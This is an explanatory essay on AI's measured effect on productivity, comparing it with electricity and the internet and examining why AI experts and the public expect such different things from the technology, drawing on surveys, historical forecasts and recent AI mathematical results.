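An industrial revolution changes what a whole economy can produce, which people can't observe directly by using a chatbot or a phone. They can tell whether ChatGPT helped them with a letter. To find out whether this kind of help has made a country richer, economists look at labor productivity, the value of what people produce per hour of work.

Even a large improvement in productivity is hard to feel at first. Suppose productivity growth rises from 1.5% to 2.5% a year. If pay keeps up, a household with an income of $80,000 earns about $800 more after a year than it otherwise would have, and a rent increase could easily cancel that out. After ten years, its income is about 10% higher than it would have been with slower growth, but the household can't see that lower income to make the comparison.

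### Solow's remark and the electric motor

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." American companies had been buying computers since the 1950s, yet productivity had grown more slowly since the early 1970s than before. This mismatch became known as the productivity paradox. A technology can be in wide use for years before it visibly affects productivity.

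The economic historian Paul David argued in 1990 that electricity had also been slow to raise productivity. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but by 1900 electric motors drove only about 5% of the machinery in American factories. They did not reach half until the early 1920s. Manufacturing productivity began to grow much faster only then, four decades after Edison's station opened. David calculated that the spread of motors could account for about half of the acceleration.

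The delay came from the way factories worked. A steam engine turned a long shaft, and belts ran from the shaft to each machine. Machines had to stand near the shaft, even if that didn't suit the order of the work, and a fault in the shaft could stop all of them. The first factories to use electricity mostly replaced the steam engine with one big motor and kept the shafts and belts. This saved some fuel but changed little else.

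The large gains came when owners put a separate motor on each machine. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-story buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the others. But this meant building a new factory, and an owner whose old one still worked had good reason to wait. Rinehart (2026), retelling David's account in testimony to the US Senate Banking Committee, places the turning point after 1914–17 and stresses that electricity helped only manufacturers willing to redesign their factories.

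### Why productivity can fall before it rises

In 2021 Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson turned this idea into a general theory, the productivity J-curve. A firm that adopts a new general-purpose technology has to train its staff and develop better working methods. These methods are valuable, much like a new machine, but statisticians mostly don't count them as part of the firm's output.

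Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 of goods a year. For two years, ten of them reorganize the firm around AI instead of producing goods. From the third year, all 100 produce goods again, each 8% more than before.

| Year | Workers producing goods | Workers reorganizing | Measured output | Output including the reorganization, at cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before AI | 100 | 0 | $10.0 million | $10.0 million |
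| 1 and 2 | 90 | 10 | $9.0 million | $10.0 million |
| 3 onward | 100 | 0 | $10.8 million | $10.8 million |

Measured productivity falls by 10% and then rises by 20%, although the workers were never idle and the firm ends up only 8% more productive than when it began. On a graph, this dip and the higher climb after it look roughly like a letter J.

Another reason the later figures are too high is that nobody recorded the $2 million of reorganization as an investment. Its whole return therefore looks like growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that extra labor and equipment cannot explain. If the firm had spent the $2 million on a machine, economists would have credited some of the extra output to the machine instead.

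The J-curve explains how a useful technology can look useless for a while. But an early fall in measured output doesn't show that a technology is useful, because output would have fallen to $9 million in the first two years even if the ten workers had achieved nothing.

### When the internet's gains came and went

American productivity grew by about 1.5% a year for two decades until around 1995, when growth rose to nearly 3%. Growth slowed again around 2004. *Will AI Be the Next Growth Engine?* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, puts average growth at 2.3% a year from 1947 to 2007 and 1.6% since. Its preferred explanation is that the gains from each general-purpose technology eventually run out, but it says the cause of the slowdown is not entirely clear.

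Krugman, the economist who now says AI does nothing for most Americans, predicted in 1998 that by about 2005 it would be clear that the internet had affected the economy no more than the fax machine had. He reasoned that "most people have nothing to say to each other". Smith replies that the productivity boom was already well under way, and that the internet was helping companies reorganize their supply chains and find customers, suppliers and workers.

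However, the internet cannot have started the boom. Only 14% of American adults were going online in 1995, and few firms could have reorganized around it by then. More likely, the boom began with the computers that companies had been buying for decades and rapid improvement in their chips, and the internet then added to the gains. If so, computers took about forty years to affect the productivity figures, while the internet took much less time because offices already had computers.

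The boom then faded just as the internet was becoming much more useful to ordinary people. Smartphones spread during some of the weakest years for productivity growth since the Second World War. Productivity might have grown even more slowly without them, but the United States had no visible boom as they spread. Clarke and colleagues also found no robust link between cellular service and how well firms did. Yet smartphones are among the things people would demand the most money to give up. Most of that value is consumer surplus, which GDP leaves out, so weak productivity figures are poor evidence that a technology does little for the public.

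Not every technology takes decades to bring economic gains. Fishermen in Kerala earned more soon after they got a mobile phone signal, because they could call buyers without changing their boats.

### What the figures show for AI

Recent American productivity growth is weaker than the latest quarterly figure suggests. Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026) gives an annual rate, which is what growth would be if the quarter's pace lasted a whole year. Over the full year to that quarter, productivity rose by 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* (2026). The two figures imply that productivity grew at an annual rate of only about 1.6% in the previous three quarters, the same as the average ITIF gives for the period since 2007.

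The 2.1% also matches the average that Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated for the period since the end of 2019. ChatGPT appeared almost halfway through that period. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by US Federal Reserve staff, concludes that AI has had a small effect on total productivity so far and that the recent pickup probably reflects causes older than generative AI.

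Britain's productivity figures are stronger, but they are no better evidence of AI's effect. McKeogh and Ortega-Argiles (2026) report in *Q3 2026* that output per hour rose by 2.5% in a year. But hours worked fell by 0.5% in the same year, and the statistics office had just changed how it estimates hours worked. Since 2019, output per hour has grown by only about 1.2% a year.

AI's effect on productivity is easy to confuse with the effect of spending on AI. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) used the Federal Reserve's economic model to estimate that building data centers had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. The first figure is small partly because he assumes that 75% of the extra investment is spent on imports. Both effects come from demand, as builders get paid and shareholders who feel richer spend more, so they would exist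 even if nobody used the data centers. Furman thinks AI has also begun to raise productivity, but he calls the signs of this "debatable and not large".

Workers report larger gains. Bick and colleagues found that in late 2024, the time people said generative AI saved them came to 1.4% of all working hours. If workers had put all of that time into equally productive work, output per hour would have risen by about 1.4%. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* questions that assumption. An employee who finishes a report an hour early may take a longer lunch, which benefits the employee but doesn't raise GDP. The savings are also people's own estimates, and the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

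To see why helpful tools can add so little, Bick and colleagues break the total gain into the contributions of separate tasks:

gain in productivity = sum over all tasks of (share of work × share of workers using AI × gain when they use it)

If a task makes up 5% of all work, 30% of the people who do it use AI, and AI makes them 20% more productive, the economy gains 0.05 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.3%. A better model raises only the 20% figure, at least until more people start using it.

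Few workers use AI in some jobs that seem well suited to it. Based on what AI can do, Bick and colleagues estimated that 54% of receptionists would use it, but only 8% did. For bank tellers, the figures were 52% and 18%. The researchers suggest that rules on confidential data, fixed procedures and limited computer skills may be holding these workers back. Some of this could change with time, since experienced users apply AI to more of their tasks. People who started early may have been keener, but comparisons of people's use across tasks and between work and home also suggested that users learn with experience.

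Executives see less benefit from AI than their employees do. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives for *Firm Data on AI*, and about nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment. Orrell (2026), in *THE DAILY SCRAPE*, summarizes an October revision. By then 78% of firms used AI, and executives thought it had added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the past three years, or about 0.6% in total. If nine firms in ten still had no gain, the remaining tenth must have gained about 6% on average.

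That matches Furman's impression. In *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, he divides firms into three groups. Most are not yet using AI on a large scale. Some have hired people to work out how to use it and are less productive for now, as the J-curve predicts. Perhaps 10% have worked it out and gained a lot. He puts AI's total contribution to American productivity since 2019 at about 0.5 percentage points.

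The executives expect AI to add 0.6 points a year over the next three years, three times as much as before. American firms in the survey also expected to spend about $2,000 per employee on AI this year. A firm that produces $200,000 per employee would need to produce 1% more to cover that, so many firms have probably spent more on AI than they have got back so far.

Their forecasts of use are harder to reconcile with this optimism. According to figures from the same survey published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab, firms in most of the seven countries expect to use generative AI less in three years' time, with the largest falls in the United States, Britain and Germany. They expect to make more use of other kinds of AI, such as robots and machine learning for data processing. On balance, only 4% of firms expect to go from using no AI to using some. Executives may be planning to drop unprofitable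 uses and get more out of the rest. They may also have answered one question hopefully and another cautiously.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found a similar gap within American firms, where executives perceived larger productivity gains from AI than the researchers could measure. The gains seemed to come mainly from new products and higher demand rather than from cutting costs. Both take time to show up in revenue, so the executives may have noticed real gains before they could be measured.

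### A normal delay or a small gain

*One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports Brynjolfsson's view in February 2026 that productivity growth had doubled in 2025 and that the economy was entering the "harvest phase" of the J-curve, when the delayed gains arrive. But Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Yicai that total factor productivity had fallen in 2026, meaning that the same workers and equipment were producing less. The J-curve also predicts a fall while firms are still reorganizing, so neither claim is strong evidence of whether the gains have begun to arrive.

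The economist Daron Acemoglu expects the gains to stay small, but his estimate now looks too low. *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) quotes his conclusion that "it is difficult to arrive at very large macroeconomic gains" from the tasks that AI models are meant to do. In a 2024 calculation similar to the formula above, he estimated that AI would take over or assist with about 5% of work within ten years and cut its cost by about 14%, adding roughly 0.7% to productivity over the decade. Executives already report nearly that much after three years. Acemoglu also relied on experiments with early chatbots, before AI agents could finish software jobs that take a skilled person a day.

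Another possibility is that AI is more like the light bulb than the electric motor. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Federal Reserve economists aren’t sold that AI will actually make workers more*, describes a Federal Reserve staff paper that uses this comparison. Electric light brought a large gain by letting people work after dark, but the gains ended once every workplace had it. Motors kept raising productivity because people kept finding new ways to arrange work around them. If AI is like the light bulb, it could be very popular with its users and still raise growth for only a few years.

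The history of electricity and computers is weaker evidence than it seems that AI will raise productivity later. People remember the electric motor because it eventually did so. Many other inventions had no effect on productivity in their first four years or later, and studies of delayed gains leave them out.

Still, a delay seems the better explanation of the low figures so far. AI has improved a lot since most firms first tried it, and METR's estimates of its effect on programmers went from a slowdown to a probable speedup within a year. Most workers use AI for only part of what it can already do. Firms also show few signs of having reorganized around it, and the factories in David's study gained little from electricity until they reorganized. The low figures therefore reflect how little firms have changed as well as what AI can do.

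However, a delay does not mean that large gains will follow. The boom of 1995 to 2004 added about 1.5 percentage points a year to growth. Executives expect AI to add 0.6 points over the next three years. Furman told Yicai that his best guess was a rise from 1.5% to 2.5% a year, rather than the 10% growth some people in Silicon Valley hope for. Federal Reserve officials agree that AI will be transformative but think it is too early to tell how, according to the Gulf Times' *The Fed Is Fixated on AI*. If growth is still around 2% in 2030, after several more years of heavy spending, a delay will be a much less plausible explanation.

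### Who receives the gains

Shareholders have gained most so far. Furman finds that seven companies account for about two fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared. Those seven more than tripled in value, while the rest of the market rose by about half. Selling AI has been more clearly profitable than using it. Orrell describes a comparison by the economist Torsten Slok in which revenue per worker and profit margins rose at the seven largest technology companies but stayed flat at the other 493 firms in the S&P 500 share index.

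Some of the costs have reached people who own no shares and never use a chatbot. The New York Fed (2026) finds that demand from AI companies has raised the price of components such as memory chips, making consumer electronics more expensive. Furman points out that the boom also puts upward pressure on interest rates, which holds back housing. These people will also gain if higher productivity eventually lowers prices or raises wages, but they face the higher costs first.

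Britain's industrial revolution is the standard example of workers waiting a long time to benefit from new technology. The economic historian Robert Allen calls this wait Engels' pause, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English factory workers in 1845. Allen estimated that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while wages adjusted for inflation rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and wages by 123%. In his account, the new machines greatly increased the demand for capital, so most of the early gains went to profits. Owners reinvested those profits, and wages rose once there was enough capital to employ workers productively.

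Historians disagree about how long the pause lasted and whether it was a pause at all. Charles Feinstein calculated that the living standards of an average working-class family improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had earlier found that workers' wages nearly doubled after about 1820, and Gregory Clark's later figures also show larger gains than Feinstein's. Much of the dispute concerns what workers paid for rent, bread and clothing, which the surviving records cover unevenly. Along with machines, wars with France and a fast-growing population held wages down. Both sides' figures show that workers' pay had risen little by 1815, after three decades of major inventions.

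## How experts and companies shape expectations

People who call AI a new industrial revolution often build it or sell the equipment for it. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said in May 2024 that the next industrial revolution had begun. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said AI would be "10 times bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and maybe 10 times faster". The remark appears in *Introducing LEAP*, a summary of forecasts about AI.

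Taken literally, this is an enormous claim. By Robert Allen's estimate, output per worker in Britain rose by 46% in the sixty years after 1780, or about 0.6% a year. Achieving the same rise ten times faster, in six years, would require growth of about 6.5% a year, and a rise ten times as large in those six years would require about 33% a year. Hassabis presumably did not calculate these figures. But people who hear that an industrial revolution is coming expect to notice it, and most would not notice growth of 0.6% a year.

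### How a promise becomes a standard

Sociologists of expectations study how people act when they believe predictions about a technology whose future is still uncertain. They are less interested in whether the predictions come true. Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) introduced the field in a journal editorial, *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*.

A new technology has few users and little revenue, so its developers attract attention and money mainly by promising what it will do later. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) quotes the sociologist Harro van Lente, who wrote that promises can "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions".

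Once people have spent money on a promise, the developers who made it have to deliver. Investors ask how close the company is to succeeding, researchers choose projects that lead towards the promised result, and rivals pursue it too because they are afraid of missing out.

People then judge the product against what was promised. Brown and Michael studied xenotransplantation, the use of animal organs and tissue in human patients. Supporters had presented animals as a convenient supply of organs, but expectations changed greatly amid disputes over whether patients' bodies would reject the organs and whether animal diseases would spread to people. When such promises fail, whole professions and industries can lose credibility. Members of the Expectations Network, a research group started in 2002, argue that early hype often far exceeds the results.

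AI has gone through the first two stages. Private investors put about $130 billion into it in 2024. In January 2025, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any mental task a person can, would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term. A company that has announced a target like that can't easily tell its investors that it has settled for something less ambitious, such as a good writing assistant.

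Ordinary users encounter the promise at the third stage. The art teacher who uses a chatbot to tidy up her messages to parents has a useful word-processing tool, but it falls far short of an industrial revolution. Early mobile phones had an easier standard to meet because their buyers compared them with payphones.

People made grand promises about the internet too. Brown and Michael mention Al Gore's "information superhighway", a phrase that helped make the internet's future seem inevitable. Americans still approved of the internet, so grand promises alone do not make a technology unpopular.

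Memory also favors the older technologies. Brown and Michael point out that people revise their memories of what they expected to fit what happened. People also tend to credit a success to the device and forget how much else had to go right. Someone judging AI against the internet is therefore likely to compare AI companies' promises with what the internet became, and to forget the promises about the internet that failed.

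### How far apart experts and the public are

For *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025), McClain, Kennedy and colleagues surveyed 5,410 American adults in August 2024 and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts lived in the United States and had been authors or speakers at one of 21 AI conferences. The table shows how many people in each group expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years. It includes some figures that Stanford HAI republished from the same surveys.

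| Positive effect on | AI experts | US adults | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% | 50 |
| The economy | 69% | 21% | 48 |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% | 40 |
| The United States overall | 56% | 17% | 39 |
| School education | 61% | 24% | 37 |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% | 15 |
| The news people get | 18% | 10% | 8 |
| Elections | 11% | 9% | 2 |

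The public sample was random and weighted to match the population. The expert figures represent only the experts who answered, because nobody knows what a representative sample of AI experts would look like.

Experts were much more optimistic than the public about AI's effect on work, money and health, but nearly as pessimistic about its effect on elections and news. They were also slightly more likely to be highly concerned about people getting inaccurate information from AI (70%, compared with 66% of the public). The question about work covered how people do their jobs. When asked about the number of jobs, 39% of experts and 64% of the public expected fewer, so some experts must expect AI to improve work for a smaller number of workers.

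The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys experts from universities, companies and policy organizations about the pace and benefits of AI. It also surveys about 1,400 members of the public and 60 superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions in geopolitical forecasting contests. In *Introducing LEAP*, the median expert predicted that generative AI would assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030, up from about 4% in late 2024, while the median member of the public predicted 10%. Stanford HAI's highlights give the experts' figure as 80%, but this is evidently a misprint, because the text of the same chapter and *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) both give 18%.

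Experts also expected self-driving cars to make 20% of American ride-hailing trips by the end of 2030, compared with the public's 12%. Across all the forecasts, the public expected less progress than the experts in 71% of cases and more in 21%.

LEAP compares AI with earlier inventions using a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Credit cards are at level 7, a technology of the decade. Electricity is at level 8, a technology of the century, and agriculture is at level 9. In 2025, experts on average gave AI a 63% chance of reaching at least level 8 by 2040, and the public gave it a 43% chance.

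The panel answered this question again in April and May 2026, for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Among people who answered both times, the average level that experts expected rose from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25, despite how much had happened in AI over those nine months.

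Even so, the public expects AI to matter more than credit cards, and people may dislike it partly because they expect it to matter.

The same survey asked about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years, and 57.5% of experts and 42% of the public expected it to be positive. The expert figure is almost the same as in the Pew survey, but the public figure is 25 points higher. The year and a half between the surveys doesn't explain the difference, since Pew found only 16% of the public positive in February 2026. A likelier reason is that LEAP's public group is largely people who were especially engaged in earlier research. Weighting can match the group to the country on age and education, but it can't correct for their interest in forecasting, so Pew's random sample is the better guide to ordinary Americans. If LEAP's group is typical of people who think a lot about the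 future of AI, more than half of the gap Pew found between experts and the public could come from interest in the subject rather than expertise.

Between October 2025 and February 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute and its partners surveyed 401 ordinary people about economic growth, along with three groups of specialists: 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in industry or policy, and 38 forecasters with strong records. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that the median forecast in every group was 2.5% a year, a little above the usual official and private forecasts of about 2% and far from what Hassabis described. The experts and the public therefore disagree mainly about whether AI will be good for people, and very little about how much it will add to growth.

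### Why experts expect more

Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, discussed the gap between experts and the public on the podcast 80,000 Hours. She pointed out that experts know AI well and also make their living from it. Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, added that people who thought AI would do harm might not have gone into the field. Knowledge, self-interest and selection would all make experts more positive, so the size of the gap doesn't show which matters most.

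Among the experts, 63% of men but only 36% of women expected AI to be good for the country. For these figures to average 56%, about three quarters of the experts must have been men. With equal numbers of each, the average would have been about 50%, so the shortage of women accounts for only six or seven points of the 39-point gap between experts and the public. Female experts were also three times as likely as women in general to be positive (36% to 12%). But knowledge still leaves a lot of room for disagreement, because male and female experts, who present at the same conferences and presumably know similar things about AI, differed by 27 points.

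Where experts work seems to affect whom they trust. Among experts working at companies, 39% had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 60% of those at universities and 59% of the general public.

Whether employers affect what experts predict is less clear. LEAP compared the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists. Of 408 comparisons between these groups, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. Economists at universities have little to gain from exaggerating AI, yet they made similar predictions to people in the industry. This is decent evidence that self-interest isn't the main explanation for experts' forecasts, but it could still influence forecasts at the leading AI companies, because only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at one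 of the five biggest.

The heads of those companies make far more extreme forecasts about jobs than the panel does. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said that AI could push unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. That August Elon Musk endorsed a prediction that AI and robots would replace all jobs by 2030. The median LEAP expert, by contrast, predicted that white-collar employment would grow by 2% by 2030. People who hear about AI mainly from its best-known executives therefore hear more extreme forecasts than experts generally make.

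LEAP chose its superforecasters for their forecasting record rather than for any work on AI. In the 2026 survey, 69.8% of them expected AI to be good for the country, a larger share than among the experts, so people can be optimistic about AI without working in it. But superforecasters may resemble experts in other ways, such as having education and jobs that make new software more of an opportunity than a threat.

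Daily use probably contributes to AI researchers' optimism too. They write a lot of code, which is the work where AI agents save the most time, so they see AI at its best almost every day. They may then assume that it will help nurses and plumbers as much. But use can't be the whole explanation, because among ordinary Americans, frequent users of AI were just as likely as non-users to expect it to harm jobs.

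In some cases experts probably know more than the public. For example, 62% of experts expected fewer jobs for truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public, perhaps because the experts knew more about self-driving vehicles. This prediction is not optimistic, at least for truck drivers.

Among experts, 76% also thought AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally, compared with 24% of the public. Most of these experts are probably right, because they work in AI. A third of the public was not sure, and Yam compared these people to undecided voters.

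### What earlier experts got wrong

The best-known failed forecast about mobile phones was far too low. In the early 1980s, AT&T reportedly asked the consulting firm McKinsey how many cellular phones people would be using by 2000, and McKinsey answered about 900,000. The usual source is an October 1999 article in The Economist, which applied the number to the whole world, but most later versions apply it to the United States. People who repeat the story rarely cite McKinsey's own report, so it is uncertain exactly what AT&T asked.

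The consultants' forecast of 900,000 subscribers by 2000 was far too low. The United States passed that number in 1987 and had about 109 million subscribers by the end of 2000, more than 120 times as many. According to The Economist, the consultants had noted that handsets were heavy, batteries ran down quickly, coverage was patchy and calls cost too much. These problems were real at the time, but all of them later eased. AT&T later spent more than $11 billion on McCaw Cellular to enter the mobile phone business.

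If the story is even roughly right, mobile phones did not need experts to promote them. Demand exceeded forecasts as phones got smaller and calls got cheaper. Phone companies advertised heavily, but people could buy and try the phones that week.

The astronomer Clifford Stoll made a similar mistake about the internet. In Newsweek in February 1995, he ridiculed predictions that people would shop, read newspapers and book flights online. His local mall, he wrote, did more business in an afternoon than the whole internet did in a month. Stoll made this mistake even though he had been online for two decades and had written a bestseller about tracking down a hacker. He described the internet of 1995 fairly accurately, since hardly anyone was shopping there yet, but like McKinsey's consultants, he assumed an early product's faults were permanent.

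A few years later, industry executives and officials made the opposite mistake, repeating that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it had grown about that fast in 1995 and 1996, but had then slowed to doubling about once a year. Over three years, the claimed rate would multiply traffic by almost 2,000, and the actual rate by about eight. A company that built for the claimed rate would have laid nearly 250 times too much cable.

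Telecommunications companies laid far more cable than they could use, and several went bankrupt. The Nasdaq share index, which is full of technology companies, fell by 78% between March 2000 and October 2002. This fits the sociologists' account of how promises work. Investors put in money because of a growth figure that had once been true, builders treated it as a target, and many of them were ruined when customers did not appear on schedule.

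A few weeks before internet shares peaked, most users told Gallup that the internet had improved their lives, and they kept using it when investors turned out to be wrong and the shares collapsed. Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn, and a service can be very useful without earning enough to justify the company's share price. A crash in AI shares would therefore be weak evidence of whether chatbots help people.

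These three cases show that experts have both overrated and underrated technologies that the public went on to adopt. But people remember them because the errors were so large, so they can't show how often experts are wrong or whether they more often overrate or underrate new technologies.

LEAP's early forecasts about AI now look too cautious in at least one area. In 2025, its experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Alpöge proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude in November 2026. A 60% chance by 2040 is compatible with such an early success, but a quarter of the experts had put the chance at 30% or less. According to Stanford HAI, the public had given AI better odds than the experts did. The public's forecast may have been closer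 because people knew less about how hard the problem was.

The panel was also cautious about AI agents. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked how long a software task AI could complete with 80% success by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The median expert said 3.4 hours. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

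### A revolution in mathematics that few people can see

Many open problems besides the Riemann hypothesis have been solved. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematicians mentioned them in paper titles and abstracts. Of the top 100, 32 were solved in the six months to early December 2026, more than in 1992 to 2025 combined. The previous record for a whole year was four. AI solved five of the top ten.

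Many of these results arrived on October 6, 2026, when OpenAI released work on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, report that its model had solved 63% of them completely and special cases of another 27%. For nine problems with usable data, Binder estimates an average computing cost of only about $110 per problem, though the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the motion of fluids, cost about $2.7 million.

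Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects the first responses of astonished mathematicians. Tim Santens called the results "almost unbelievable" and said he had thought of one of them as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer wrote that he was "stunned" to find a favorite technique of his, which he had used with a colleague in a recent paper, in the solutions to two OpenAI problems that seemed unrelated to him.

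Sauer could see what the model had done because he had spent years with the same tools, but almost nobody else can. Most people have never heard of these problems, can't follow the solutions and had no use for an answer. A computer program can check that a proof is correct, but that doesn't help people who don't understand what it proves, so they learn only that experts are impressed.

In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use so far for any of the October results. His example is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners use to process signals. The standard method takes time proportional to n log n, where n is the number of values in the signal. The new method replaces log n with (log n) to the power of 0.9999999999999. If the methods did not differ in any other way, this would shorten a year-long calculation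 on a billion values by about a hundred-thousandth of a second.

Aaronson thinks anyone who dwells on this misunderstands mathematics. He expects that if people understood the ideas in all 372 papers, they would find new uses for them, some practical. This is plausible, because it has happened many times before. Number theory had no obvious commercial use until it became the basis for secure online payments. But in that case too, the benefit came long after the mathematics, and shoppers saw only a padlock symbol in their browser, with nothing to credit the mathematicians.

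People who are unmoved by these results have not yet benefited from them, so they are not overlooking a benefit. The results are strong evidence of what AI can do, which matters for predicting what it will do next, but someone deciding whether a chatbot has improved their week can reasonably ignore them.

### Announcements and warnings

Newport complains that ordinary people can't avoid hearing about AI, both from excited enthusiasts and in "dark, disturbing, relentless accounts" of changes they can't control. People who bought iPods did not first hear years of predictions about the end of work. He writes that most people don't care which of two new models did better on a programming test. He wants companies to tell the public when they have a product that will noticeably improve people's lives, and to leave the public alone until then.

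Newport draws on an article in The Verge by Elizabeth Lopatto, who argues that technology companies used to find a need and fill it, but now invent a future and expect customers to go along. He had made a similar complaint in 2015, writing that it was not the customer's job to figure out why an Apple Watch might be useful. The watch later sold in very large numbers. Newport may have been right that Apple had not explained what it was for, but people may still find a use for a product that its maker fails to explain.

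Polling supports Newport less than one might expect. Yam reports that 36% of Americans think people describe AI as a smaller deal than it is, and another 36% think the description is about right, so at most 28% think people exaggerate it. This surprised Yam, who sees many headlines about AI every day. People who follow AI closely may be more tired of hearing about it than the public is. But the answers don't show that the public enjoys the publicity, since someone who thinks the dangers deserve more attention could also say that people make too little of AI.

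An executive who warns that AI may put a tenth of workers out of a job is also saying that the product is extremely capable, which may interest investors. An office worker who hears the warning learns that AI is powerful and that they might lose their income, but not what AI could do for them. Such warnings could easily raise people's estimate of AI's importance while lowering their opinion of it, which is roughly what the polls show.

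It is harder to show that the warnings caused the public's concern. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped in 2023 and hardly changed after Amodei and Musk made their 2025 predictions about jobs. Pew also asked people who rated AI's risks to society as high to explain why in their own words. According to Yam, 27% mentioned the erosion of human abilities and connections, 17% mentioned losing control of AI, and only 9% mentioned job losses. If people were mostly repeating what executives had told them about unemployment, more should have mentioned jobs. Many mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001: A Space Odyssey*, films from which people learned to worry about intelligent machines decades before ChatGPT, and Yam could not think of a similar film about smartphones.

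The messages about jobs also conflict. Newport describes news reports that blamed AI for a shortage of entry-level jobs for graduates, then a later report that hiring was recovering and AI was creating some of the new jobs. Someone who reads both learns very little about how AI affects jobs but has more reason to think about it.

What people hear about an AI beforehand can change how useful they find it, and experiments can test this effect more directly than polls. In 2023, Pat Pataranutaporn and colleagues at MIT had 310 people talk to a chatbot about mental health, after telling some that it had caring motives, some that it had manipulative ones, and some that it had none. Those who expected a caring chatbot found it more trustworthy and more effective. The experiment involved one short description and one conversation, so it doesn't show whether years of hype make people like AI more,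 or disappoint them.

### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 paper, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer a less dramatic comparison. They think AI will matter as much as electricity or the internet, and will spread as gradually. Companies can release a better model in months, but people need much longer to turn it into reliable products, and organizations need longer still to change how they work. They expect society to have decades to adapt, and think the most pressing problems are familiar ones, such as unfair hiring software and job losses in particular industries.

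Quartz points out that this view doesn't suit the industry, because a technology that takes decades to pay off won't help a company raise billions this quarter. The view also gives companies no excuse to skip safety testing in order to win a race. That may explain why the public hears less about it than about predictions that AI will save humanity or wipe it out, though being bad for fundraising doesn't make the view correct.

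Scott Alexander and other members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, replied in 2025 with *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. They expect AI to take over much of AI research, speeding up progress before institutions have adapted. They also doubt that adoption has to be slow, because many professionals started using chatbots without waiting for their employers to reorganize.

The evidence on adoption fits both sides. Generative AI has spread faster than the internet did, as Alexander's side would expect, but most workers use it for only a few of their tasks, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The mathematical results seem harder to reconcile with the "normal" view, since solving 32 famous problems in six months is not gradual progress. But mathematics has few of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. A proof needs no factory, customers or safety license,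 and a computer can check it. A hospital that wants to use AI for diagnosis has to deal with doctors, patients, insurers and regulators, who don't work faster when a model improves.

The difference between Narayanan and Kapoor and the average expert is also smaller than it appears in public debate. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity, as do most LEAP experts. In the 2026 survey, 53% of the experts who had answered both times thought "technology of the century" the likeliest outcome, up from 38% nine months earlier. Narayanan also co-wrote the panel's 2025 report. For someone wondering what AI will do for them, the more important disagreement is about how long the change will take. Electricity took about forty years to transform American factories, and a person who hears a chief executive say "industrial revolution" is unlikely to expect it to take that long.
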